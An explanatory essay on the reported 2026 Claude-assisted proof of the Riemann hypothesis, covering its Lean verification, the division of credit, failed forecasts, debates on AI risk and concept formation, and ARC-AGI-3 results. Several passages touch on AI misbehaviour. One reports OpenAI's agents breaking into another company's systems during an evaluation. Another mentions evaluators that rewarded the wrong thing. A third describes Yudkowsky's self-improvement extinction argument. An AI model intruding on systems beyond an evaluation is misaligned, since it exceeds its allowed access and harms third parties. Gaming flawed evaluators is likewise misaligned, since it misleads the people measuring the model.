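Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 but about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million, according to the New York Times report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Nobody can predict the next prime from the earlier ones, but a formula due to Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts roughly how many there are. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 78,627, an error of 129 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that the error up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

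Bernhard Riemann approached the primes through the zeta function, which for s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Multiplying 1/(1 − 1/p^s) over all the primes p gives the same value, so the function contains information about the primes. At s = 2 the sum is about 1.645, and the first four primes alone give 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24 × 49/48 ≈ 1.595. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and found that its zeros determine the error in the prime count. Each zero with real part between 0 and 1 adds a wave to the error, and the wave's height grows like x raised to the zero's real part. If every real part is 1/2, the waves grow like √x. A single zero with real part 0.6 would produce errors of around 10^12 at x = 10^20, compared with around 10^10 if the hypothesis is true (leaving out smaller factors).

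The generalised hypothesis makes the same claim about the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions used to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as primes whose last digit is 3. Alpöge's proof covers these functions too.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but not a conventional paper. He claimed the written version ran to more than 250,000 unreadable pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he said the page count was a joke and apologised for the reactions to it, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Lean code does exist, although he concedes that much of it is unnecessary.

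People could trust the theorem without reading the 17 million lines of its proof, but they had to check that it stated the Riemann hypothesis correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier. Alpöge's theorem uses that statement, so neither he nor Claude could have substituted an easier one.

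The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the day after the announcement, certifies the result and describes the checks. Two programs confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the library, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming the usual set theory. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

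Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a detailed log of his checks of the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checker accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in 27 minutes 42 seconds. Sutherland found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the hypothesis is not hidden among its assumptions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that the certificate does not extend beyond the Dirichlet functions.

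The length of the original proof was a poor guide to the argument. On 25 November Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 300,000 lines, meant to be readable, and a compact one of about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines, which is less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version a day later, according to Techno-Science.

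### What experts have understood so far

The checks leave almost no doubt that the hypothesis is true, but they don't show why. By early December no human fully understood the proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

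Rubinstein has started to write the argument out for people, with help from Claude and two other companies' models. His second draft is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects mathematicians to get a readable version below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that he shortened an earlier argument much more, reducing the one behind OpenAI's October result to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

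The overall shape of the proof is already clear. A reading project has mapped the Lean library in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into three steps:

1. Arithmetic puts a ceiling only slightly higher than √x on certain sums over primes. The ceiling holds throughout long windows that start as far out as you like. A window that starts at 10,000 ends at 10,000^(3/2), or a million.
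2. Analysis shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would conflict with these ceilings. Hence there is no such zero.
3. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs around the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero at 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, which step 2 excludes, so every zero in the strip lies on the line.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. The difficulty is in the first step, where Claude made the suggestion that Alpöge singles out in his note.

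### Stepanov's method and the length of the chain

The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where remainders after division by a prime p replace ordinary numbers. In that setting, the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation can have. For example, if p = 7, x and y each run from 0 to 6, and you would expect y² = x³ + 1 to have about 7 solutions. It has 11. The theorem limits the gap to at most 2√p, which is about 5.3 here.

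Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every x that gives a solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so there are at most D such x. That bound is far too high to be useful, so Stepanov made his polynomial vanish many times at each such x. For example, x − 3 has a single zero at 3, while (x − 3)² has a double zero there, which counts twice toward the degree. If the polynomial vanishes M times at each of N values of x, then N × M is at most D, so N is at most D/M.

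Higher multiplicity also forces the degree up. Leaving out constants, the cap exceeds the expected count by about p/M + M. For p near 10,000, this excess is

- about 10,000 when M = 1,
- about 1,010 when M = 10,
- about 200 when M = 100,
- about 1,010 when M = 1,000.

The best choice is M = √p, and the excess is then of the same size as √p, as the theorem requires.

Multiplicity depends on calculus, because a double zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative, but whole numbers have no derivative. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge compares what was missing to "differentiating whole numbers". The proof instead used a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift converts one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, and each lift in the chain imitates some of the effect of extra multiplicity.

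For a sum over primes up to X, Claude then suggested a chain of length √X, which means about 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expects this to astonish mathematicians, presumably because they would look for a short chain of fixed length. Stepanov's trade-off makes √X look natural in hindsight, and Alpöge asks what else it could have been. But Claude had to take the analogy seriously enough to propose a construction that grows without limit, and then use a lot of other number theory to make it work.

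No designer had listed that step, so it is a sign of open-ended search. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, thinks Claude's approach looks more like Deep Blue's brute force. The 17 million lines might suggest that, but they are the length of the finished text, not the number of possibilities Claude tried, which nobody has published.

### The jockey and the horse

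Alpöge's note is the main evidence on who did what. It supports roughly the following division:

| Part of the work | Who did it, by Alpöge's account |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge |
| Choosing the simpler setting and the two ideas to combine | Alpöge |
| Finding the matching situation for whole numbers | Alpöge, as guide |
| Trying a chain of theta lifts | Alpöge and Claude together |
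| Length of the chain | Claude |
| Most of the technical steps near the end | Claude |
| Translation into Lean | Alpöge and Claude together |

He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and concedes that he has not yet mastered parts of the mathematics. His timeline starts on 6 October with a technique from OpenAI's release and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis, so a rival company's model also contributed at the start.

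The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". This fits the first few weeks, when Alpöge chose the direction and Claude supplied speed and knowledge. It fits the end less well, because Alpöge could not follow every step Claude took, and Claude chose some of the direction.

It's hard to tell how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. In August, Anthropic published a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function, which came out of an unsuccessful attempt by Claude to resolve the hypothesis itself. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude succeeded. His guidance may have made the difference, but Anthropic may also have improved the model in the meantime, and OpenAI introduced a new technique in October. Nobody has reported giving the November model the problem without Alpöge's help.

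His record suggests that his involvement matters. He used a Claude model to refute the Jacobian conjecture in July. On the day of the Riemann announcement, he and Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. But he has access to models that the public does not, and OpenAI's model refuted the unit distance conjecture without a person guiding it. A skilled person seems to extend what the strongest models can do, but such models can sometimes solve famous problems alone.

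This account rests on the word of one participant, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic went public the same week, though Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of the timing. The Lean checks verify the theorem without relying on anyone's honesty, but they cannot show how the work was divided. Only the full record of his conversations with Claude could do that, and he has not released it.

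### Masullo's unfinished manuscript

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public a separate attempt at a proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, told the New York Times that the 940-page manuscript takes a completely different approach and is credible, without major gaps. Masullo says that it is not in a state to be submitted or circulated.

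If mathematicians complete and accept this proof, it will show that one person with enough time could have settled the hypothesis using existing knowledge. That would suggest the problem was somewhat closer to being solved than most experts thought, but not that a narrow system could have solved it. For now, the manuscript is a promising draft, whereas computers have fully checked Alpöge's proof.

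### Forecasts that the proof overtook

Almost nobody expected a proof in 2026. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said in August that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Marcus scolded an OpenAI employee in September 2024 for suggesting that AI might solve it. The forecasts below come from Mowshowitz, Häggström and Understanding AI. Metaculus is a website that pools predictions, and superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

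| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A resolution in the 2040s |
| Tao | October 2026 | Around 2050, by people and AI together |
| Metaculus | Days before the proof | A resolution in 2035 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would fall by the end of the year |
| Claude | November 2026 | 0.05 per cent chance within 40 days |

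Some of these forecasts were worse than others. Events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten, so the superforecasters may have judged sensibly. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users rarely update their numbers, which made the site's estimate too late even before the announcement. Claude called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated and failed to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

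The errors show that people overestimated the problem's difficulty, underestimated the models, or both. Simon and Newell made the opposite mistake in their 1958 predictions. People may also have overcorrected after the latest surprise. Within a week, a betting market's implied probability that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction.

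### Yudkowsky's warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, responded to the proof with alarm. He called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said people had been calling it that for three decades. According to Snider (2026), who disputes his conclusion in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Yudkowsky had named it as a dangerous threshold in an earlier post. Sutherland had said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet".

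Yudkowsky's argument has three parts:

1. The methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".
2. Making AI better at making AI is such a thing.
3. The same methods may therefore lead, within an unpredictably short time, to AI that threatens human extinction.

He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, so this uranium is not immediately deadly, but the same production line could enrich it further.

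He also addresses the suspicion that AI has been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A system that solves a random 6 per cent of hard problems, about OpenAI's rate in October, will solve some impressive ones if it tries thousands. But it has only a 6 per cent chance of solving a particular problem named beforehand. Solving the named problem is therefore much better evidence of strength than solving one chosen afterwards.

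The protection is incomplete because people named more than one problem. Häggström remembered a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as naming the Riemann hypothesis, but found on checking that Alexander had used P versus NP. If people had named five problems, the same system, with a 6 per cent chance on each, would have a 27 per cent chance of solving at least one (1 − 0.94^5). Still, the Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous of them, and Alpöge had hoped to work on it since he was a student, so he did not choose it for being easy.

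None of this shows that proving the hypothesis required general ability. Naming a problem in advance prevents people from picking the evidence afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the problem tests what they think it does. Hofstadter also named chess as a test in advance, and Deep Blue passed it without general ability. Claude is far broader than Deep Blue, but people knew that before the proof.

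Yudkowsky's first step does not depend on the strict reading, because it is a claim about transfer to other testable tasks. The main difficulty is that tests of those tasks can be expensive and hard to trust. A computer checked the whole Riemann proof in minutes, and a persuasive but wrong argument could not have changed the result. Finding out whether a new way of training AI works can take a long and expensive training run, and the measure may reward the wrong thing, as AlphaEvolve's faulty evaluators did. But AlphaEvolve improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, so the same methods can be used for some of this work. Claude also chose √X before there was a finished proof to check, which suggests that the model can judge which ideas are promising before a definite test is available.

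Some people replied that the hypothesis must have been easier to prove than expected. Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's concerns, agreed but said that much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected. That is a fair warning about forecasts, but it gives no independent reason to think such algorithms are within reach.

### Two replies

Josh Snider agrees that models which make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, but he does not think this should make people more pessimistic. In his view, superhuman research ability arrived before "broad real-world autonomy", which is lucky for safety because people can use that ability to work out how to make later systems safe. He also finds Claude's conduct reassuring, because it kept working on a very hard problem without pretending the problem was hopeless or breaking into anyone's computers to look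 for an answer.

The strength of this reply depends on what counts as autonomy, and a commenter on his post asked how research differs from it. Working on a proof for six weeks already takes persistence and planning, though a person was steering for part of that time. Snider describes Claude as a system that people can leave unsupervised for weeks, but Alpöge's note describes a close collaboration. One project in which a system behaved well also cannot establish that such systems are generally safe. Snider himself mentions the July incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

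Another commenter objected that automated safety research helps only if there is a solution to find. If making a superhuman system reliably safe is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. If it is much harder, or impossible, the proof mainly shows that AI has become good enough to speed up its own development. The proof cannot show which is true, and safety research also has nothing like Lean to check whether an answer is correct.

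Kai Williams, writing in Understanding AI, suggests that the intelligence that solved the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. He imagines models that can solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. He treats both this and Yudkowsky's view as possibilities, and says that nobody knows which is right.

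If the possibility Williams raises is true, it counts against the view that hard mathematics brings ability in every domain. It is a much weaker reply to Yudkowsky, whose argument covers only what people can definitely test and so excludes planning a wedding. A system that cannot plan a wedding could still help to build its successor, because AI development consists largely of mathematics and code, which can be tested. Williams notes that the proof resembles the kind of optimisation that makes models more capable.

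## Whether the machine proofs needed new concepts

Yudkowsky's argument covers only tasks that people can test definitively. Another argument depends on the ability to form new concepts, which is much harder to test. It holds that the hardest problems can be solved only by inventing a new concept, and that inventing concepts takes general intelligence. If both premises are true, any system that solves the hardest problems is generally intelligent, however its developers trained it. Chess is not a counterexample, because a chess player never needs to invent a new kind of piece.

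If machines have solved the hardest problems without new concepts, the first premise, that these problems require new concepts, is false. If they did form new concepts, the argument depends on whether a narrow system could also have formed them.

### Proving something new and having a new idea

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defended a version of the second premise in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. Demski put the chance of general intelligence arriving by 2030 at about 60 per cent, and Benson-Tilsen asked what could justify so much confidence.

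Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from originating it, which he calls having it "originarily". In his view, children work out largely for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to the concept, whereas language models take the concept from human text. An originary idea need not be new to the world, since people can independently reinvent something. He considers the ability to originate ideas the one to look for in a generally intelligent system. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* makes his reason clearer. It describes general intelligence as how humanity changes the world, with people figuring out how to figure things out and then using the results to make powerful artefacts. A new concept is a tool for figuring things out, which a new theorem often isn't.

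He therefore separates proving something new from producing a concept that mathematicians find interesting and use in further theory. He expects plenty of new theorems wherever a field has a body of formal rules to work through, so he treats them as weak evidence of general intelligence. He would treat a new concept as fairly strong evidence, but he allows that some interesting concepts might be within reach of systems that are not generally intelligent. "New concept" might be as loose a category as "programming", which covers both building a routine web form and inventing an algorithm, even though a system that can do the first may be far from able to do the second.

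That caution is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test, because anyone can dismiss a machine's concept as easy. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that people who see a language model do something impressive and conclude that it is surprisingly intelligent should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. This is fair for any one task, as it was for chess. But if people apply it to every task, no performance could count as evidence of general intelligence, so they need to say beforehand what kind of concept would count.

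In his reply, Demski borrows a phrase from an audience member at an earlier debate, who had suggested that language models could reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. Demski thought that a system that reached it would surpass every human expert on questions of expertise, even without the creativity that Benson-Tilsen has in mind. He admitted that the models of the time fell well short. They explained category theory as well as a textbook would, but made basic mistakes on slightly unfamiliar questions, and their proofs of new theorems often assumed what they were supposed to prove. The results of autumn 2026 have made that admission out of date, and many of them look like what he described, theorems within reach of known methods that nobody had derived.

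Demski also proposed an "inductive closure", which adds whatever a system can infer from examples. He cited an experiment in which models saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write out the function. For instance, a model that has seen 1 become 2, 2 become 5 and 3 become 10 might answer x² + 1. Benson-Tilsen replied that this only attaches a label to ideas the model already has. He is right about this example, since the model already knows about squaring and adding. But most new mathematical definitions also combine older ones, which raises the question of what a definition contributes.

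### What a definition adds

A definition never makes a new theorem provable. It is an abbreviation, and replacing it everywhere with what it stands for leaves the proof valid but makes it longer. Suppose a proof has 30 definitions after the first, and each one uses the previous one twice. Written out in full, the last contains 2^30 copies of the first, which is more than a billion. So a problem "needs" a new concept only in the sense that no one could feasibly find or write down a proof without it.

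A chessboard puzzle shows how a concept can replace a long search. Remove two opposite corners from the board, which leaves 62 squares, and try to cover the rest with 31 dominoes. Trying arrangements one by one could take a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and since every domino covers one of each, covering the board is impossible. The puzzle doesn't require the squares to have colours, so colouring is an idea that the solver brings to it. The same idea shows that a knight can't visit all 25 squares of a 5 × 5 board once each and return to its starting square, because it changes colour with every move and the tour would take an odd number of moves.

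A solver that can efficiently handle long proofs needs fewer such ideas. A SAT solver can settle the domino puzzle on an ordinary board by cases, although the work grows very quickly with the size of the board. Deep Blue's speed similarly made up for its lack of judgement. The first premise may therefore be true for people, who can't read a million lines, but less true for machines.

### Bessis on definitions

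David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks mathematics rewards the wrong achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) he quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who said the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis says that under the field's unwritten rules, definitions earn no points and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems.

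His evidence is a theorem that he ranks as his second best, from a 2006 preprint in a specialised area of algebra called Garside theory. The proof takes a few pages, and he found the statement easy to write down. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians took up his definitions, and a 700-page book now uses them. Bessis used one as the "magic ingredient" in solving a classical conjecture, which the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2015. He says that in solving the conjecture he was a "social parasite" on his own work writing the definitions.

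Here a new definition helped solve a hard problem, which supports the first premise, although this doesn't show that the definition was necessary. The case gives less support to the second premise. Bessis says he built the framework by replacing the axioms of an existing theory with slightly more general ones and then carrying the change through a dozen or so classical papers, like a giant find-and-replace. Language models should be good at carrying the change through. Identifying a change worth making would be harder for them, and Bessis counts that as the achievement.

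### Tao before and after the Riemann proof

Tao expresses the same doubt in terms of method by distinguishing intelligence from general cleverness, which relies on ad hoc means. He compares the effect to a magic trick, because awe at the result can fade once people learn how it was done. He suggests treating current tools as random generators of thoughts that are sometimes clever and often useful. But human proofs can also look obvious in hindsight, as Tsimerman warned about the unit distance proof, so fading awe doesn't show that a solver lacked intelligence.

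In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he applied a similar standard to the Riemann hypothesis. He said mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or that someone has to connect two previously unconnected areas. Connecting two areas is a much weaker requirement, and a machine arguably met it in May, when OpenAI's model applied towers of number fields to a problem about points in the plane. According to Zador, Tao said on a podcast in October that AI still couldn't touch the hypothesis and that it would take something beyond current AI.

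His position that month on the purpose of mathematics was close to Bessis's. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, reported by The Indian Express, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. He called open problems "lighthouses" that guide people exploring the subject. He thinks the insights from failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, so solving a problem too quickly may keep those insights from appearing.

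On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a very early look suggested the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. The Langlands programme is a web of theorems and conjectures linking number theory to highly symmetric functions, and arithmetic geometry uses geometry to study whole-number and fractional solutions of equations. Both are large theories developed over decades. If Tao's first impression holds up, the proof is a better example of connecting known areas than of creating a new type of mathematics, though it could still contain new concepts that nobody has yet identified.

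According to Tao, the stronger Navier–Stokes solution that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that day, in which no outside force acts on the fluid, follows one of the routes that specialists expected. That route is to build, by computer, an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, and then to prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The machine's contribution may have been very large, but the strategy already existed.

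### Tests for a new concept

Mathematicians can look for a new concept in a machine proof in three ways:

1. They can see whether later papers use a definition or method from the proof on other problems.
2. They can see whether the proof becomes much shorter once somebody states its main idea.
3. They can ask experts whether the idea is new.

Colouring the chessboard passes the first two tests easily, but each test can mislead. A paper may cite a theorem without using the ideas in its proof, and if a model repeats its own trick across several papers in one release, that is not independent evidence that the trick is useful. Reuse can also be slow. Nine years passed between Bessis's preprint and the paper that solved the conjecture.

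Proofs can shrink without any new idea. Suppose a machine writes out the same 50-line argument 40 times, which takes 2,000 lines. Stating the argument once and citing it in two lines each time takes 50 + 80 = 130 lines, a fifteenfold reduction that only removes repetition. An idea that also shortens other proofs is better evidence of a new concept.

Experts can judge within days whether a proof needed new concepts, but each knows only part of the literature, and knowing that a machine found the proof may bias them in either direction. Judging a written description of the idea without being told its origin could reduce this bias.

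### The October and November proofs

OpenAI's weak form of the Riemann hypothesis does poorly on the third test. Leech and colleagues put its originality at "nothing much", with a question mark. The paper does contain a new sieve, which is a method for estimating how many numbers survive after striking out the multiples of certain primes. But its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that it uses many things people had toyed with but hadn't had "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, was astonished by the theorem itself, which he called a very strong intermediate result that nobody imagined anyone would prove "without also getting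 RH". His reaction suggests that experts had misjudged how much could be proved with familiar ideas, not that the model had a new one.

The October release does better on reuse. Four other papers in it cite this result, and at least one later paper follows it up, but the best example is a lesser argument about Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that would disturb estimates of how many primes leave a given remainder. The theorem was redundant because another method gave a stronger result. But Alpöge recognised the argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, and within six weeks he had used a version of it as a starting point for his own proof. This agrees with Bessis's view that a theorem can matter less than the ideas behind it. But Alpöge recognised the method because it resembled one from 1969, so the example shows that a machine can put an old idea into a useful new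 form.

Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, assesses another machine proof in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Two players share quantum particles but cannot communicate while they play a game. If they can't be certain of winning one copy, how fast does their chance of winning n copies at once fall as n grows? In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least at a polynomial rate, such as 1/n, and left open whether it falls exponentially, as 0.9^n does. At 100 copies, 1/n is 1 per cent and 0.9^n is about 0.003 per cent. He presumes that OpenAI's proof of the exponential rate is correct. It starts where his paper stopped and extends it with techniques that are probably known, "in some collective fashion", to specialists in two other areas of mathematics. A month earlier, he had tried the problem on GPT-5.5 with little progress.

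The evidence on the Riemann hypothesis is much less settled. Keating thought at first glance that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the October one. James Maynard told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof is theory-building and how much is existing technique. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, but Maynard's comment doesn't support a claim that strong.

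There are at least two candidates for a new concept. Alpöge calls one of the two ideas he combined "new and shocking", because with it a relative of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians had counted among their greatest triumphs becomes very simple. He is not a neutral judge, and it is unclear from his note whether he or Claude had the idea first. The other candidate is the chain of theta lifts that replaces multiplicity. Theta lifts are decades old, but a chain whose length grows like √X seems to be new. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a broader version of the hypothesis. If other mathematicians use such chains on unrelated problems, this will be the clearest case so far of a machine helping to create a concept.

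On the second test, the Lean code is already much shorter, but Alpöge writes that he may have built many "strange suboptimal choices" into the argument. Nobody yet knows how much of the reduction came from tidying and how much from understanding. He predicts that mathematicians will simplify the argument greatly, perhaps soon.

Zador tried to measure the proof's breadth. With Claude's help, he compared five proofs written in Lean, three of them originally found by people, and automatically sorted their steps into 35 fields. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps join different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five. This supports the view that the proof connects known areas, but only weakly, because Zador isn't a mathematician, the sorting relied on the names of files and results, and a link between two fields may have been standard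 for decades.

Root.cz reported that a tensor framework was behind many of the November results. This would be a promising sign of reuse if the models had created the framework, but they may all have drawn on an existing one. Aaronson's impression that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP ≠ VNP look similar fits an existing framework somewhat better, because two companies' models are more likely to find the same framework if it is already in the literature. Alpöge's note on the Riemann proof doesn't mention tensor geometry, so there is no good reason to extend the report to that result.

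### Whether mathematicians do anything else

Many mathematicians would say that they, too, work by recombining known ideas. In his reaction on Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they skilfully apply again and again. He calls the two OpenAI solutions that reuse one of his own tricks "deeply creative". He also warns his colleagues against defensively narrowing their work to whatever they currently regard as the human part of mathematics, because their role would keep shrinking.

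The usual answer is that the greatest advances are different in kind, as when Galois introduced groups. Benson-Tilsen similarly says that most people have at most one of the ideas he thinks general intelligence requires in a lifetime, and usually none. If so, the lack of such an idea can't show that a solver lacks general ability, since most people without one plainly have that ability. He could reply that everyone formed ordinary concepts such as "chair" as a child, and that a great mathematical concept is only a more visible product of the same ability. But then small concepts should count for machines too, such as the set of primes that Aristotle defined for an Olympiad problem. Evidence of concept formation would then be less rare but much less impressive.

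Whether a proof needs new concepts also depends on when someone attempts it. Fermat stated his last theorem in the 1630s, and Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s relied on concepts that nobody had in Fermat's lifetime. When Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, the Langlands programme did not exist. Proving the hypothesis may have required new concepts, and people may have supplied nearly all of them by the time Claude worked on it. In that case the first premise is correct about the history of the problem, but little follows from it about the abilities of whoever took the last step.

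A more direct experiment would train a model only on mathematics written before some date, say 1820, and then give it problems that people solved with later concepts. If it invented the concept of a group, it would have had the idea originarily in Benson-Tilsen's sense, even though the idea is old to everyone else. This would be difficult because far less text survives from before 1820, and later editions could leak modern ideas into it. A failure might only mean that the model had too little to learn from. But a success would be hard to explain as copying, which is a possible objection to the proofs of 2026 because the models that found them had trained on so much modern mathematics.

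## How the same models perform outside mathematics

If solving hard open problems required general problem-solving ability, every system that solves them should also be able to handle unfamiliar tasks in other domains. EQP and the SAT solvers can't, because they can't attempt anything else. The language models behind the 2026 results are harder to judge. They can attempt almost any task a person could do at a computer, so they have to be judged on how well they do it.

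### Models with a record on both sides

The main gap in the evidence is that the models behind the most famous proofs have few public measurements outside mathematics. OpenAI describes the model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and reports unprecedented performance on its benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), but it gives no figures for any other field. The model behind the October manuscripts was still not public at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Alpöge also has access to unreleased models, so published scores for Claude may not describe the version that worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

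Two earlier OpenAI models have done research mathematics and also taken other tests. One is GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, is that in any network that stays connected when you remove any single link, you can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. In a pyramid with a triangular base, for example, the four faces use each of the six edges twice.

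The other model is Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra produced the ten results the company announced in August, in areas from coding theory to group theory.

### Games without instructions

The best evidence that Astra's ability extends beyond mathematics comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games from the ARC Prize foundation. The games come without instructions, so players must work out what each action does and what the goal is. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them.

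Sol at first scored only 7.8 per cent. This puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. They changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning from one turn to the next and compressed long conversations instead of losing the earlier parts. Its score tripled, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

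ARC Prize tested Astra in September under both sets of conditions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results.

| | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between turns | Notes that it chooses to write | Its hidden reasoning, and a compressed version of long conversations |
| Best score | 62.7 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
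| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |

The 99.9 per cent figure circulated widely alongside Sol's 7.8, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two come from different set-ups, and the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare companies' models, and it expects a future general intelligence to succeed there too. The set-up that produced 99.9 per cent seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they have seen. The gap between the set-ups also shows that poor memory can make a model look much less capable than it is.

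With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by trying everything. It also developed a shorthand for its notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction in one game. The notation made planning easier within that game. This is a modest form of abstraction-building, similar to the set of primes that Aristotle defined for an Olympiad problem.

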